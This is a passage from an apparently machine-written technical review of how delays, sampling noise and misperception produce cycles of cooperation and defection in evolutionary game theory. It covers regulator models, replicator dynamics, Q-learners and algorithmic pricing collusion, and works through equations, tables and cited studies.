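A sharper regulator raised the runaway rate for Q-learners, as the equation predicts. At a delay of 15 steps, the rate rose from 16% at k = 3 to 28% at k = 7 and 52% at k = 10. Above k = 10, sharpness made little difference, and the rate was only 64% at k = 40.

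The critical delay of 0.47 can't be converted into simulation steps, because the equation runs in continuous time and Itkin found that it becomes less stable when time moves in larger steps. If agents updated once per unit of time, a small deviation in the worked case would change sign and grow by a factor of about 2.3 at every step, even with no delay. The threshold also has a different meaning in the two models. In the equation, 0.72 is a share of rule-breakers, but in the simulation it is a level of average activity on a scale from 0 to 2.

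Itkin checked whether the results depended on the settings. With other learning rates and discount factors, Q-learners had a runaway rate of 65% to 75% at a delay of 20. In a more densely connected network, the three groups ranked in the same order, but 27% of reactive runs were runaways even without delay.

### A regulator that learns

Since agents can learn to exploit a slow regulator, a regulator might also learn to compensate for its delay. Itkin tested this with Q-learning agents and a delay of six steps. The learning regulator chose among six levels of force, from none to two and a half times the usual level. Its reward fell as more agents were radical and as it used more force. It relied on the same delayed alarm level as the ordinary regulator.

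| Regulator | Stable | Oscillating | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant force | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Learning | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Itkin suggests that learning turned some runaways into smaller oscillations without restoring stability, but the evidence is weak. Runaways fell from 16 of 50 runs to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Itkin describes the test as exploratory. The regulator's learning rule also used the current alarm level in one place where it should have used the old one. The paper's recommendations to shorten delays and respond gradually are better supported, since they follow from both the equation and the main simulations.

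Nobody else appears to have replicated the simulations, although Itkin has published the code. The agents can't communicate, coordinate or reason about the regulator, all of which language-model agents might do. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), apparently the companion paper that Itkin mentions, isn't an independent check because it uses the same kind of 240-agent network with a regulator that responds six steps late.

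Itkin has since studied the late correction of false claims among language models in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. Experiments with five open models produced the predicted oscillations, but these disappeared when the models answered factual questions with grounding evidence.

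## Cycles that need no delay: small samples, rare mutants and misperception

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can keep rising and falling even when every agent has current information. This can happen because strategies displace each other in a loop, or because small random errors keep pushing the agents away from a balance. Repeated swings therefore do not prove that the agents' information was late. The results below are theorems, calculations and simulations of simple programs, not measurements of language models.

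### How three strategies displace each other

Suppose a population contains only constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and constant cooperators, and agents copy successful strategies as in the replicator equation. Each pair plays so many rounds that the opening moves hardly matter. Tit-for-tat players lose 0.04 points per round because they have to keep track of their partners' moves.

When almost everyone defects, defectors earn 1 per round. A tit-for-tat player earns 0.96 against a defector but 2.96 against another tit-for-tat player, so tit for tat spreads once it exceeds 2% of the population. When few defectors remain, almost everyone cooperates, and constant cooperators save the 0.04 that tit-for-tat players lose each round. As long as defectors make up less than 4% of the population, constant cooperators earn more than tit-for-tat players and gradually replace them. A defector earns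 5 from a constant cooperator but only 1 from a tit-for-tat player, so defectors start to spread again when about half the population cooperates unconditionally. After they have displaced the constant cooperators, tit for tat can spread again.

Action errors can replace the cost in this loop, because they hurt tit for tat more than constant cooperation.

The replicator equation alone does not sustain the loop. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that with the standard payoffs and any small payoff penalty for tit for tat, defectors eventually take over permanently. They also cite a theorem that rules out limit cycles in the replicator equation with three strategies. But a limit cycle can appear if a small fraction of copies mutate into a different strategy. This was true for every choice of which strategy mutated into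 which other, and for arbitrarily small penalties and mutation rates in suitable combinations. In one example, 8% of the copies of defectors became constant cooperators. Defectors were then nearly absent for most of each cycle and returned in brief spikes.

These are true limit cycles that occur without delay or randomness. But in many of the examples, a population that starts with too many defectors settles near full defection rather than cycling.

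### How long a finite population spends at each strategy

Chance matters more in a finite population. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found the same loop among these strategies, from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back. Averaged over time, the population could be concentrated entirely on tit for tat. This was surprising because constant defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any rival earns against it.

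To see why, suppose mutants are very rare. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2004) shows that the population then spends almost all its time with everyone using the same strategy. How long it stays with each strategy depends on how likely a single mutant is to take over. The table gives the results for 100 players who play ten-round games, reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and produce every kind of mutant equally often. The payoffs are the standard ones, except that S is 0.1.

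| | Tit for tat costs nothing | Tit for tat costs 0.8 per game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Chance that one constant cooperator takes over from tit for tat | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Chance that one defector takes over from constant cooperators | 41% | 41% |
| Time spent at constant defection | 17% | 58% |
| Time spent at tit for tat | 81% | 39% |
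| Time spent at constant cooperation | 2% | 3% |

Constant cooperation never lasts, because defectors invade it easily. Tit for tat lasts much longer because a lone defector has almost no chance against it. Usually only constant cooperators replace it, and they have little or no advantage over it, so their spread depends partly on luck.

Tit for tat also needs luck to displace defectors. It earns less than they do until it makes up about 5% of the population, or 10% if playing it carries a payoff penalty of 0.8. Chance can lift it over that threshold in a group of 100, but is much less likely to in a group of 10,000. Its long-run success therefore depends on the penalty and the population size.

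Mutants matter just as much when there are more strategies to choose from. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses simulations in which populations of more than 500 kept moving in and out of cooperation. It attributes more than 80% of these transitions to mutants that earned the same as everyone else, spread by chance, and then let another strategy invade, as constant cooperators let defectors invade.

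The amount of cooperation depends on which mutants appear. Models usually assume that all mutations are equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation under other plausible patterns of mutation. Mutations would rarely be equally likely among AI agents, because an operator that edits an agent's instructions is more likely to make it slightly more lenient than to replace its whole strategy at random.

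### Two learners with small samples

Two learners can produce this kind of loop without a population. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) studies two learners, Alice and Bob, who play each other repeatedly. In each ten-round game, each learner chooses to always cooperate, always defect or play tit for tat. The payoffs are those in the table above, with a cost of 0.8 for tit for tat, and Galla measures them per round.

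Each learner keeps a score A for every strategy and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to e^(βA), so a larger β makes it favour high scores more strongly. The learners keep these probabilities fixed for a batch of N games. Each then works out what every strategy would have earned on average against the partner's N choices, and updates its scores:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + average payoff in the batch.

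The memory loss λ determines how quickly old results fade. In Galla's main example, λ = 0.01, so a result loses half its weight after about 69 batches. If one strategy steadily earned 0.1 points more per round than another, its score would end up 10 points higher. With the example's β of 0.1, the learner would then choose the better strategy about 2.7 times as often as the other.

With an infinitely large batch, each learner would know its partner's probabilities exactly, and the learners' strategies would spiral into a fixed point with a mix of all three as the swings died out. With the same λ and β but batches of ten, the swings continue indefinitely. The learners' information is current, because neither changes strategy during a batch, but their samples are unreliable. If Bob chooses tit for tat 80% of the time, a sample of ten is typically off by about 13 percentage points, compared with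 about 1.3 for a sample of 1,000.

Although the swings never stop, defection is rare on average. In every case for which Galla shows averages over time, the learners stayed close to tit for tat. Learners with perfect memory and perfect samples would instead converge on constant defection.

The type of cycle depends on how fast the learners forget. In the continuous-time version of Galla's equations with perfect samples, only the ratio of λ to β matters. When the ratio is very small, the learners settle near constant defection. At a somewhat higher ratio, they can either settle there or enter a cycle that needs no noise. At a higher ratio still, the mixed fixed point replaces the cycle, and only noise can sustain the swings. If the learners forget almost everything, they may choose nearly at random.

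Galla also assumes that each learner can see which strategy its partner chose. But tit for tat and constant cooperation look identical to a partner that always cooperates. Learners that had to infer strategies from moves might confuse these two, and the loop depends on the difference between them.

### Why random errors keep the swings going

Sampling errors sustain the swings because they arrive faster than the old ones fade. Suppose the learners are slightly away from the fixed point. Without noise, their strategies would rotate around it while the deviation shrank by 2% per batch. Each new batch adds a random disturbance of typical size s. Independent disturbances add up in squares, so the average squared deviation V eventually satisfies

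V = 0.98²V + s²,

which gives a typical deviation of √V = 5s. If the deviation shrank by only 0.5% per batch, it would be 10s. The disturbances have no rhythm of their own. The rhythm comes from the rotation, much as a child's swing moves at its own pace even when someone pushes it at random moments.

The typical sampling error is proportional to 1/√N, so the swings shrink in the same proportion as N grows. A batch four times as large halves them. Galla's simulations agreed well with this rule for moderate and large batches, and reasonably well for batches of ten, but the rule failed when the learners updated after every game.

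A cycle of this kind is visible only if the rotation is fast enough compared with the damping. *Endogenous Quasicycles and Stochastic Coherence in a Closed Endemic Model* (2010) shows this for the spread of a disease. When disturbances fade too quickly relative to the rotation, the infections still fluctuate but have no characteristic period. ("Quasicycle" is the usual name for a noise-sustained cycle in physics and biology.)

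The same mechanism works in populations, with population size in place of batch size. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, analysed the game that Imhof and colleagues had simulated. In their example, the mixed fixed point is stable in an infinite population if each kind of mutant makes up more than about 0.16% of offspring. At 1%, a population of 12,000 still cycled, with a period of about 126 units of time. Because the damping is weak, with some settings the swings can be about as large as the strategies' average shares even among 10,000 players. Bladon and colleagues warn that an observer who watched for much less than one period might see only the cooperative part of the cycle.

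### Chaos without chance

Larger samples do not eliminate every irregular swing in cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, studied a mixed population of simple strategies that respond only to the outcome of the previous round. Cooperation could rise and fall periodically or fluctuate in a way that seemed unpredictable. Repeated small invasions by several kinds of mutant at once could be enough to keep a population from settling.

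Chaos involves no randomness, so such a run would repeat exactly if restarted from the same state with the same mutants, whereas Galla's learners would follow a different path each time they drew new samples. Enlarging a chaotic population also would not shrink its swings towards a fixed point, whereas enlarging the population in Bladon and colleagues' model does.

### Misperception that comes from old records

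Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillatory cooperation prevalence emerges from misperception*, report swings in cooperation that need only two strategies, cooperation and defection. In their simulation, 10,000 players on a grid each play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1.2, mutual cooperation earns 1, and the other outcomes earn nothing.

Players decide whether to imitate a neighbour by comparing average payoffs. They average their own payoffs from the last M rounds and the last M payoffs they recorded for the neighbour. Each attempt to record a neighbour's payoff succeeds with probability p. A player that imitates a neighbour adopts the rate at which that neighbour cooperated over its last M rounds.

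| Memory M | Chance of recording a payoff p | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Disappears |
| 100 | 1 | Steady, above 80% |
| 20 | 0.2 | Irregular fluctuations |
| 100 | 0.2 | Large swings with a fairly regular period |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the swings to misperceived payoffs. Every payoff a player records is correct, but the records are misleading because they are old. At p = 0.2, a player takes five times as long to collect 100 payoffs from a neighbour as at p = 1. When a player starts defecting among cooperators, its high earnings take a long time to show up in its neighbours' records, so cooperation keeps spreading. Later, when defectors are surrounded by other defectors and earn little, the records still include good payoffs from when they cooperated, so others keep imitating them.

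This is a delay, even though the model has no delay parameter. The result resembles the copying populations with late payoffs more than Galla's learners. One could separate the two explanations by giving players fresh payoffs with random errors of the same size. If the swings disappeared, the age of the records must have caused them.

### Whether learners stay noisy

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, used a mathematical model and simulations to test whether noise disappears as learners improve. From time to time, a player compares its current payoff with what its other action would have earned, and switches with a probability that depends on the difference. A sensitivity β determines how closely the player's choices follow payoffs. At β = 0 the player switches half the time regardless of payoffs, and at a very high β it switches only when it would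 gain. Players whose sensitivity earns them more have more offspring, so sensitivity evolves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity often rises without limit, because the more sensitive of two players defects more often and earns more. When everyone becomes more sensitive, both players earn less. With the standard payoffs, the formula gives a cooperation rate of 50% at β = 0, 23% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5, and the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.67 and then to 1.02.

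In many snowdrift games, sensitivity stops rising at a finite value because more erratic players have an advantage. In one example, if one driver shovels while the other sits, the shoveller earns 0.1 and the sitter earns 1.5. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. A shoveller with β = 2 will stop with a probability of 45% when it gets the chance, even though stopping lowers its payoff by 0.1. Its more sensitive partner then tends to start shovelling. Once the erratic player is earning 1.5, it is much less likely to switch back, so it sits more often than its partner. In some stag hunts, the population splits into groups with different sensitivities.

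Competition between learners therefore does not always remove noise, and reducing noise would not always stop a cycle. In Galla's equations, raising β without changing λ lowers λ/β, which can turn a fixed point into a limit cycle.

### How to tell the cycles apart

Rerunning a group of agents under different conditions can show what keeps its behaviour swinging. The table covers cycles sustained by noise, limit cycles caused by delay, and punishment phases that are part of an equilibrium, like Green and Porter's price wars. It assumes that the agents follow the same rules in every rerun.

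| Test | Noise-sustained cycle | Limit cycle from a delay | Punishment phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make samples ten times larger | Swings shrink to about a third | Swings keep their size and become more regular | Phases become rarer but no milder |
| Cut the delay to almost nothing | Swings continue, perhaps smaller | Swings stop | Phases continue but start sooner after a bad signal |
| Remove the noise | Swings gradually die out | Swings continue | The current phase ends and no new one starts |
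| Inspect the frequency spectrum | One broad peak | A narrow peak, often with smaller ones at multiples of its frequency | No clear peak if phases are rare |

For copying populations, the equivalent of larger samples is a larger population. In the punishment column, larger samples mean a more accurate shared signal, which reduces false alarms.

To remove the noise from learners like Galla's, a researcher can give them each other's exact probabilities instead of samples. The researcher can then disturb the agents once and see how they respond. If noise sustained the cycle, the swings will shrink until the system returns to balance, whereas in a limit cycle they will return to their original size. Agents that use punishment phases will either ignore the disturbance or punish for the usual length of time.

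The frequency spectrum shows how much of the movement occurs at each frequency. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is useful when nobody can rerun the agents. Noise can advance or delay a limit cycle, and nothing corrects its timing afterwards. Over a long record, these shifts broaden the peak in the spectrum, so even a very stable limit cycle can look irregular, as *Stable limit cycles perturbed by noise* (2015) shows. The paper gives formulas that could in principle distinguish such a cycle from one sustained by noise. Chaos can also produce a broad spectrum.

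A single test can mislead when noise and delay act together. Just below the critical delay, noise sustains large swings that shrink with either larger samples or a shorter delay. *Intrinsic noise and two-dimensional maps* (2014) finds that the theory behind the square-root rule becomes less accurate near the point where a limit cycle appears, so the rule is also less reliable there. If larger samples make the swings grow, delay is the likely cause, because independent misreadings can damp an oscillation caused by delay, as they did in the opportunistic groups.

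Swings that continue without noise or delay must come from how the strategies interact, or from something slow in the environment, such as a resource that takes time to recover. If the agents are copying each other, the next step is to stop introducing new variants. In Toupo and colleagues' model, that would end the cycle but leave the population defecting.

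## Reinforcement learners with noisy and late rewards

A reinforcement learner does not need to see what others earn, whereas an agent that copies success does. Many studies of reinforcement learners in social dilemmas use Q-learning or a close variant. The findings below are theorems, calculations and simulations, and the pricing algorithms studied set prices only in simulated markets.

### Two learners without memory

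A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, or state, that it can tell apart. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each round, the learner moves the number for the action it took part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × highest Q in the next state].

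Here r is the reward, δ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how far the number moves. The learner usually takes the action with the highest number. With probability ε it explores by choosing at random, since otherwise it might never learn that it had underrated an action.

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any memory of past moves, so each learner's table has only two values, one for cooperation and one for defection. Let the learning rate α be 0.1 and the discount factor δ be 0.9. They have cooperated for a long time, so each values cooperation at 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and each values defection at 25. A then defects while exploring and earns 5. Its target is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, so its value for defection rises to 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 32 = 25.7. After twelve such trials this value is just above 30, and A starts to defect even when it isn't exploring. B then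 earns nothing by cooperating, and its value for cooperation falls by 1% per round. After 19 rounds it drops below 25, and B tries defection too.

A had learned that defection was worth 32 against a partner that cooperated, but when A acted on this, its partner stopped cooperating. Each learner's environment changes as the other learns, so the theorem that guarantees convergence for a single Q-learner does not apply, because it assumes a fixed environment.

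In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed which outcomes are stable for such learners in a dilemma where cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. When the learners have no memory, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each one's behaviour is a best response to the other's.

However, learners that start with high estimates and explore little can stay close to a second rest point, where they cooperate most of the time even though defecting would earn them more. When defection starts to look better, both learners switch to it, earn little, and quickly lower their estimates of its value. They then return to cooperating and rarely try defection again, so those estimates recover slowly. This rest point exists when ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 42% when the benefit is three times the cost. Most experiments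 use far less exploration. A high rate of cooperation among memoryless learners may therefore only mean that they have not explored enough.

### What the last round adds

A learner that remembers both players' last moves has four states instead of one, and its partner's next move can depend on the learner's current move. The table shows the value of each choice after a round of mutual cooperation, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. The last column assumes that the learner defects once and returns to mutual cooperation as soon as the partner's rule allows.

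| Partner's rule | Cooperate | Defect once |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 30.2 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 29.3 |

Tit for tat deters defection here, but two learners won't keep playing it. If one defects by accident and the other retaliates, the two start taking turns defecting, which is worth 26.3 to the retaliator, while forgiving is worth 30. Each learner therefore learns to forgive, and its partner then faces roughly the situation in the first row.

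Geng and colleagues found two cooperative rules that can be stable. Grim trigger needs δ above c/b, and win-stay lose-shift needs δ above c/(b − c), so with b = 3c the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. Win-stay lose-shift narrowly fails under the standard payoffs because 2R is no larger than T + P. If T were 4 instead of 5, a single defection would be worth 29.2 and the rule would be stable at this δ.

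Their simulations also included learners that chose among complete rules for responding to the partner's last move. Populations of these learners moved from constant defection through tit for tat to generous tit for tat. They then cycled among generous tit for tat, constant cooperation and a rule that does the opposite of tit for tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

### Exploration as a source of errors

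With two actions, a random choice picks the learner's preferred action half the time, so a learner that explores at rate ε makes the other move with probability ε/2. Its partner sees that move and may respond to it exactly as it would to an action error, but the learner needs to make such moves in order to learn.

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) worked out how much patience win-stay lose-shift requires when both learners keep exploring. The next table applies their formula to one of their games, with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2.

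| Exploration rate ε | Chance of the unintended move | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.93 |
| 0.35 | 17.5% | None is high enough |

Under grim trigger, a single random defection sends both players into mutual defection, and they return to cooperation only if both randomly cooperate in the same round. In this game, a very patient learner does better by cooperating after mutual defection and waiting for its partner to explore, so it abandons grim trigger. At ε = 0.01, this happens when δ is above about 0.986. Constant defection is stable at every exploration rate and discount factor.

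### Learning noise that helps cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn then asked how often learners reach win-stay lose-shift when constant defection is also always available. They used Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that values the next state by the learner's average choice there instead of its best one. To isolate the effects of chance, they compared learners that knew the exact average result of each action with learners that estimated it from experience.

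When learners used exact averages and a learning rate of 1, so that each jumped straight to its best response, at most 1.6% of possible starting points led to win-stay lose-shift. Slower learning raised this to at most 40–50%, provided the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. When learners instead estimated the averages from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with δ = 0.99, α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the share of 1,000 simulated pairs using win-stay lose-shift kept rising and passed 80%.

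The noise in this experiment comes from each batch being a limited sample, not from misreporting. Sampling noise also kept cooperation and defection cycling in Galla's imperfect learning. Here it seems to make pairs abandon whichever rule they have settled on, and abandon constant defection more readily than win-stay lose-shift. The simulations fit that account, since the shares using the other two rules first rose and then fell, but Barfuss and Meylahn offer it as a hypothesis. They also found no consistent effect of batch size between 1,000 and 10,000, so they have not shown that more noise produces more cooperation.

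Noise could also push learners the other way. Geng and colleagues show that in a one-shot stag hunt with little exploration, learners spend more time cooperating if R + S is greater than T + P. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, these sums are 5 and 4, so noise favours cooperation. If each player received more than 2 when both hunted hares, and the other payoffs stayed the same, noise would favour defection by the same calculation.

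The learning is also slow. The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to cooperate at high rates, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Two agents that trade once a minute would take about ten weeks in the first case and nearly two years in the second, so a one-day test would mostly show their initial behavior.

### Learners that see only part of the situation

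Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, let each of two learners see either its own last move or its partner's, but not both. In their game R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + b and S = −b, so b measures the temptation to defect. The learners had α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

When both learners saw only their partner's last move, which is all that tit for tat requires, cooperation was unstable even for small b. When both saw only their own last move, cooperation was stable up to a b of about 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32 the outcome depended on where the learners started, and above 0.32 only defection was stable. If the learners could see both moves, win-stay lose-shift would be stable up to a b of about 0.88, according to Barfuss and Meylahn's formula.

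In a third arrangement, both learners saw the same player's last move, so one watched itself and the other watched its partner. The pair kept jumping between almost full cooperation and almost full defection, even without delays or false reports. At b = 0.3 they cooperated about 25% of the time, compared with 15% when both watched themselves. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapses in cooperation to the learner that watches its partner, which discovers that it can exploit the other by defecting.

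Missing records of past behaviour affect learners much like a loss of patience. In one of the models studied by Geng and colleagues, agents meet strangers and can look up each one's reputation with probability q. They defect against anyone known to have defected last time and cooperate with strangers whose record they can't see. Learners keep to this rule only if δq is greater than c/b. With δ = 0.9 and b = 3c, they must be able to look up at least 37% of the strangers they meet.

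Noisy perception can sometimes help learners cooperate. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied two learners that face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in each round and may misperceive which one they are playing. When both learners were equally likely to be wrong, a little noise lowered their rewards, but above a critical level of noise, cooperating in both games became stable. Full defection also remained stable, so the outcome depended on where the learners started.

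For example, suppose the payoffs are those used earlier, 60% of rounds are stag hunts and the rest are prisoner's dilemmas. If both players read the game correctly, they can cooperate in the stag hunts and defect in the dilemmas, which earns them 3.4 each on average. If neither can tell the games apart, cooperating with a cooperator earns 4.2 on average and defecting against one earns 3.8, so they can keep cooperating in every round. The critical level of noise in this example is a 40% chance of misreading the game.

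The benefit depends on both players being equally ignorant. If only one can tell which game they are playing, it defects in the dilemmas, while the other still does best by cooperating. The informed player then earns 5 and the uninformed one 3. Barfuss and Mann found the same inequality in their model and concluded that an outside authority might have to keep players equally uninformed. Equal ignorance looks fragile because each player would gain by secretly becoming better informed.

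Partial observation can also create cycles, even for one learner. In one task, the learner was rewarded for moving back and forth between two places. It got stuck in a cycle with close to the lowest possible reward when it explored little and could not tell which place it was in. Remembering its last action solved the problem within two updates.

### Ten thousand Q-learners in the snowdrift game

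In the snowdrift game, populations whose agents copy one another settle into a steady state when payoffs are up to date, but populations of Q-learners may not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated 10,000 Q-learners in *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning*. In each round, one randomly chosen agent played everyone else, received the average payoff and updated its Q-table. The only state information available to each agent was its own last move.

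The payoffs were R = 6, P = 2, T = 6 + b and S = b, with b between 2 and 6 for the snowdrift game. At b = 4, for example, one third of the population cooperates at the mixed equilibrium. Cooperation stayed near its equilibrium level for a while, suddenly shot up, then sank back, and the pattern repeated. The parameters affected these oscillations as follows.

| Change | Period | Size of the swings |
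|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | Longer | Larger |
| Higher learning rate | Shorter | Smaller |
| More exploration | Shorter | Larger |

When agents ignored the future entirely (δ = 0), noise hid any oscillation. The swings also faded as the equilibrium approached an even split.

Near the equilibrium, both actions earn about the same, so the two payoff estimates in a learner's table move closer together until a small disturbance can reverse its preference. In the snowdrift game, a chance rise in cooperation increases the payoff of both actions. A defector that then tries cooperating may earn more than its table lists for defecting, because the table still reflects older, lower payoffs. It switches to cooperating, which raises everyone's payoff and prompts others to switch. Defecting would earn even more by then, but the new cooperators take time to learn this.

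Zhang and colleagues explain the cycle qualitatively and do not derive its period. Still, their explanation suggests that the table itself acts as a delay, even though no reward in the simulation arrives late. When the learning rate is low, old payoffs affect the table for longer, which fits the longer period. Shortening the reporting delay would not stop such a cycle.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same agents stopped cooperating except when they explored, which left cooperation at 1% with ε = 0.02. The outcome does not oscillate, for the same reason as in copying populations with late payoffs.

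### Pricing algorithms under noisy demand

For sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market where each could see the other's last price. The learners settled on prices well above the one-shot equilibrium. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. The researchers interpreted this as punishment that deters undercutting.

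A second study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), adapted Green and Porter's market, where firms see only a noisy price. The learners still colluded, without being instructed to and without communicating. Low prices, whether caused by a firm's deviation or a bad demand shock, could set off price wars that began harshly and gradually faded. The published version (2021) adds that the learners must have enough time to finish learning.

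*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes these strategies as remarkably similar to Green and Porter's. If so, learners can find by trial and error the shared trigger and punishment that the theory left unexplained. But the resemblance is in the pattern of prices, which can have another cause.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested the punishment reading on 1,024 pairs of learners in the original market, where prices are accurate. These pairs also learned high prices, on average two thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price. A forced price cut produced the familiar response, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. The researchers then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies.

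A forced price increase led to the same price war as a cut. That alone doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, since a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed path. It is more telling that 914 of the 1,024 pairs each had only one pattern to which prices could return, whatever the starting point. Their prices would recover from any disturbance, even if neither learner had a rule for punishing it.

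The most damaging test examined whether sellers had an incentive to keep prices high. The single price cut used in the original experiment was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as a punishment scheme would require. But the best possible sequence of deviations against each partner's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by deviating, and prices stayed high because the learners had not discovered this.

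The researchers also paired each learner with one from another run. Prices fell most of the way to the competitive level, from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is the monopoly price. This is weaker evidence against punishment, because mismatched trigger strategies can also do badly together. It still matters for regulators because it suggests that breaking up established pairs would lower prices, at least for a time. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their own learners with learning switched on, their profit gain over the competitive level fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

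In a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite, Calvano and colleagues defend the original interpretation. They argue that the response to price cuts and the way collusion depends on the discount factor distinguish collusion from high prices that merely reflect optimistic starting estimates. The exact calculation of the best deviation seems the stronger evidence, because deterrence means that deviating does not increase profit.

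The audit did not include noisy demand, so it doesn't directly test the learned price wars in the second study, but the same doubt applies to them. A price war after a demand shock could be a punishment, or it could be the pair returning to the only pricing pattern it has learned. Computing the best deviation under noisy demand would help distinguish the two explanations.

High prices also depend on how the algorithms learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a finding that learners sustain near-monopoly prices if they update their estimates only for the prices they charge, but price competitively if they also work out what other prices would have earned. Memoryless learners stay at their false resting place for a similar reason, since they rarely revise their estimate of the neglected action. Enough exploration also removes collusion, according to work reviewed in *Online Optimization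 Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). The same paper notes that there is no evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning.

### Rewards credited to the wrong action

Late rewards do the most harm when nothing identifies the move that earned them. Suppose a learner without memory credits each reward to its latest move, when the move before earned it. The learner and its partner usually cooperate. If the learner tries defecting once, it credits the defection with the 3 points from the previous round and its next cooperation with the 5 points the defection earned, so cooperation looks better than defection.

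If both players usually defect, a trial of cooperation earns 0, but the learner credits it with 1 and attributes the 0 to its next defection, so cooperation again looks better. When exploration is rare, a one-round error of this kind leads the learner to the opposite of the correct conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the error happens to favour cooperation, which a programmer might mistake for success. In the stag hunt, the same error makes hunting hares look better when the players usually cooperate.

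If each reward is labeled with its round number, the learner can wait for it and update the right entry. A delay of ten rounds then matters little to a learner that needs 100,000 rounds to change its strategy. As in copying populations, the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the time needed to adjust.

Labels aren't enough if the learner also sees its partner's moves late. To choose well, it needs to know the outcome of the last reported round and every move it has made since. With one round of memory and m rounds of extra delay, that comes to 4 × 2^m states, or 4,096 when m = 10, instead of four. A game with this larger set of states is usually called a delay-aware Markov game. The added states give the learner the information it needs, but it visits each one less often and so learns more slowly.

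Delayed damage to a shared resource raises the same difficulty. Geng and colleagues studied learners that see only whether their environment is productive or degraded. Any defection degrades it in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Unconditional cooperation is stable if δ times the loss of benefit exceeds the cost of cooperating. If the loss is 2.5 times the cost, δ must be above 0.4. If the damage took ten rounds to appear, δ would have to be above 0.91 by the same comparison. The learner would also have to see that damage was coming, because otherwise nothing in its table would connect the loss to the defection that caused it.

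### Learning without regret

Another family of methods aims to keep regret low. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round, with the other players' moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

When players repeat a one-shot dilemma without considering later reactions, such learning leads to defection at any fixed delay. With the standard payoffs, each time the learner cooperates it adds at least 1 point of regret, because defecting would have earned 1 more against a defector and 2 more against a cooperator. The share of rounds in which the learner cooperates must therefore go to zero if average regret does.

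Delayed rewards can slow a learner's shift to defection but don't prevent it. Suppose a learner with prompt rewards has regret of at most 2√n after n rounds. If rewards arrive 99 rounds late, the programmer can rotate among 100 copies of the learner, one per round, so that each copy receives the reward for its previous action before it acts again. Their total regret is at most 100 × 2√(n/100) = 20√n. After 10,000 rounds, the guarantee limits cooperation to 2% of rounds with prompt rewards and 20% with late ones. After a million rounds, the limits are 0.2% and 2%.

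A learner can also have low regret and still earn little. A learner that always defects against tit for tat soon earns 1 per round, although it could have earned 3 by cooperating. It has no regret, because regret is calculated as if the partner would have defected anyway.

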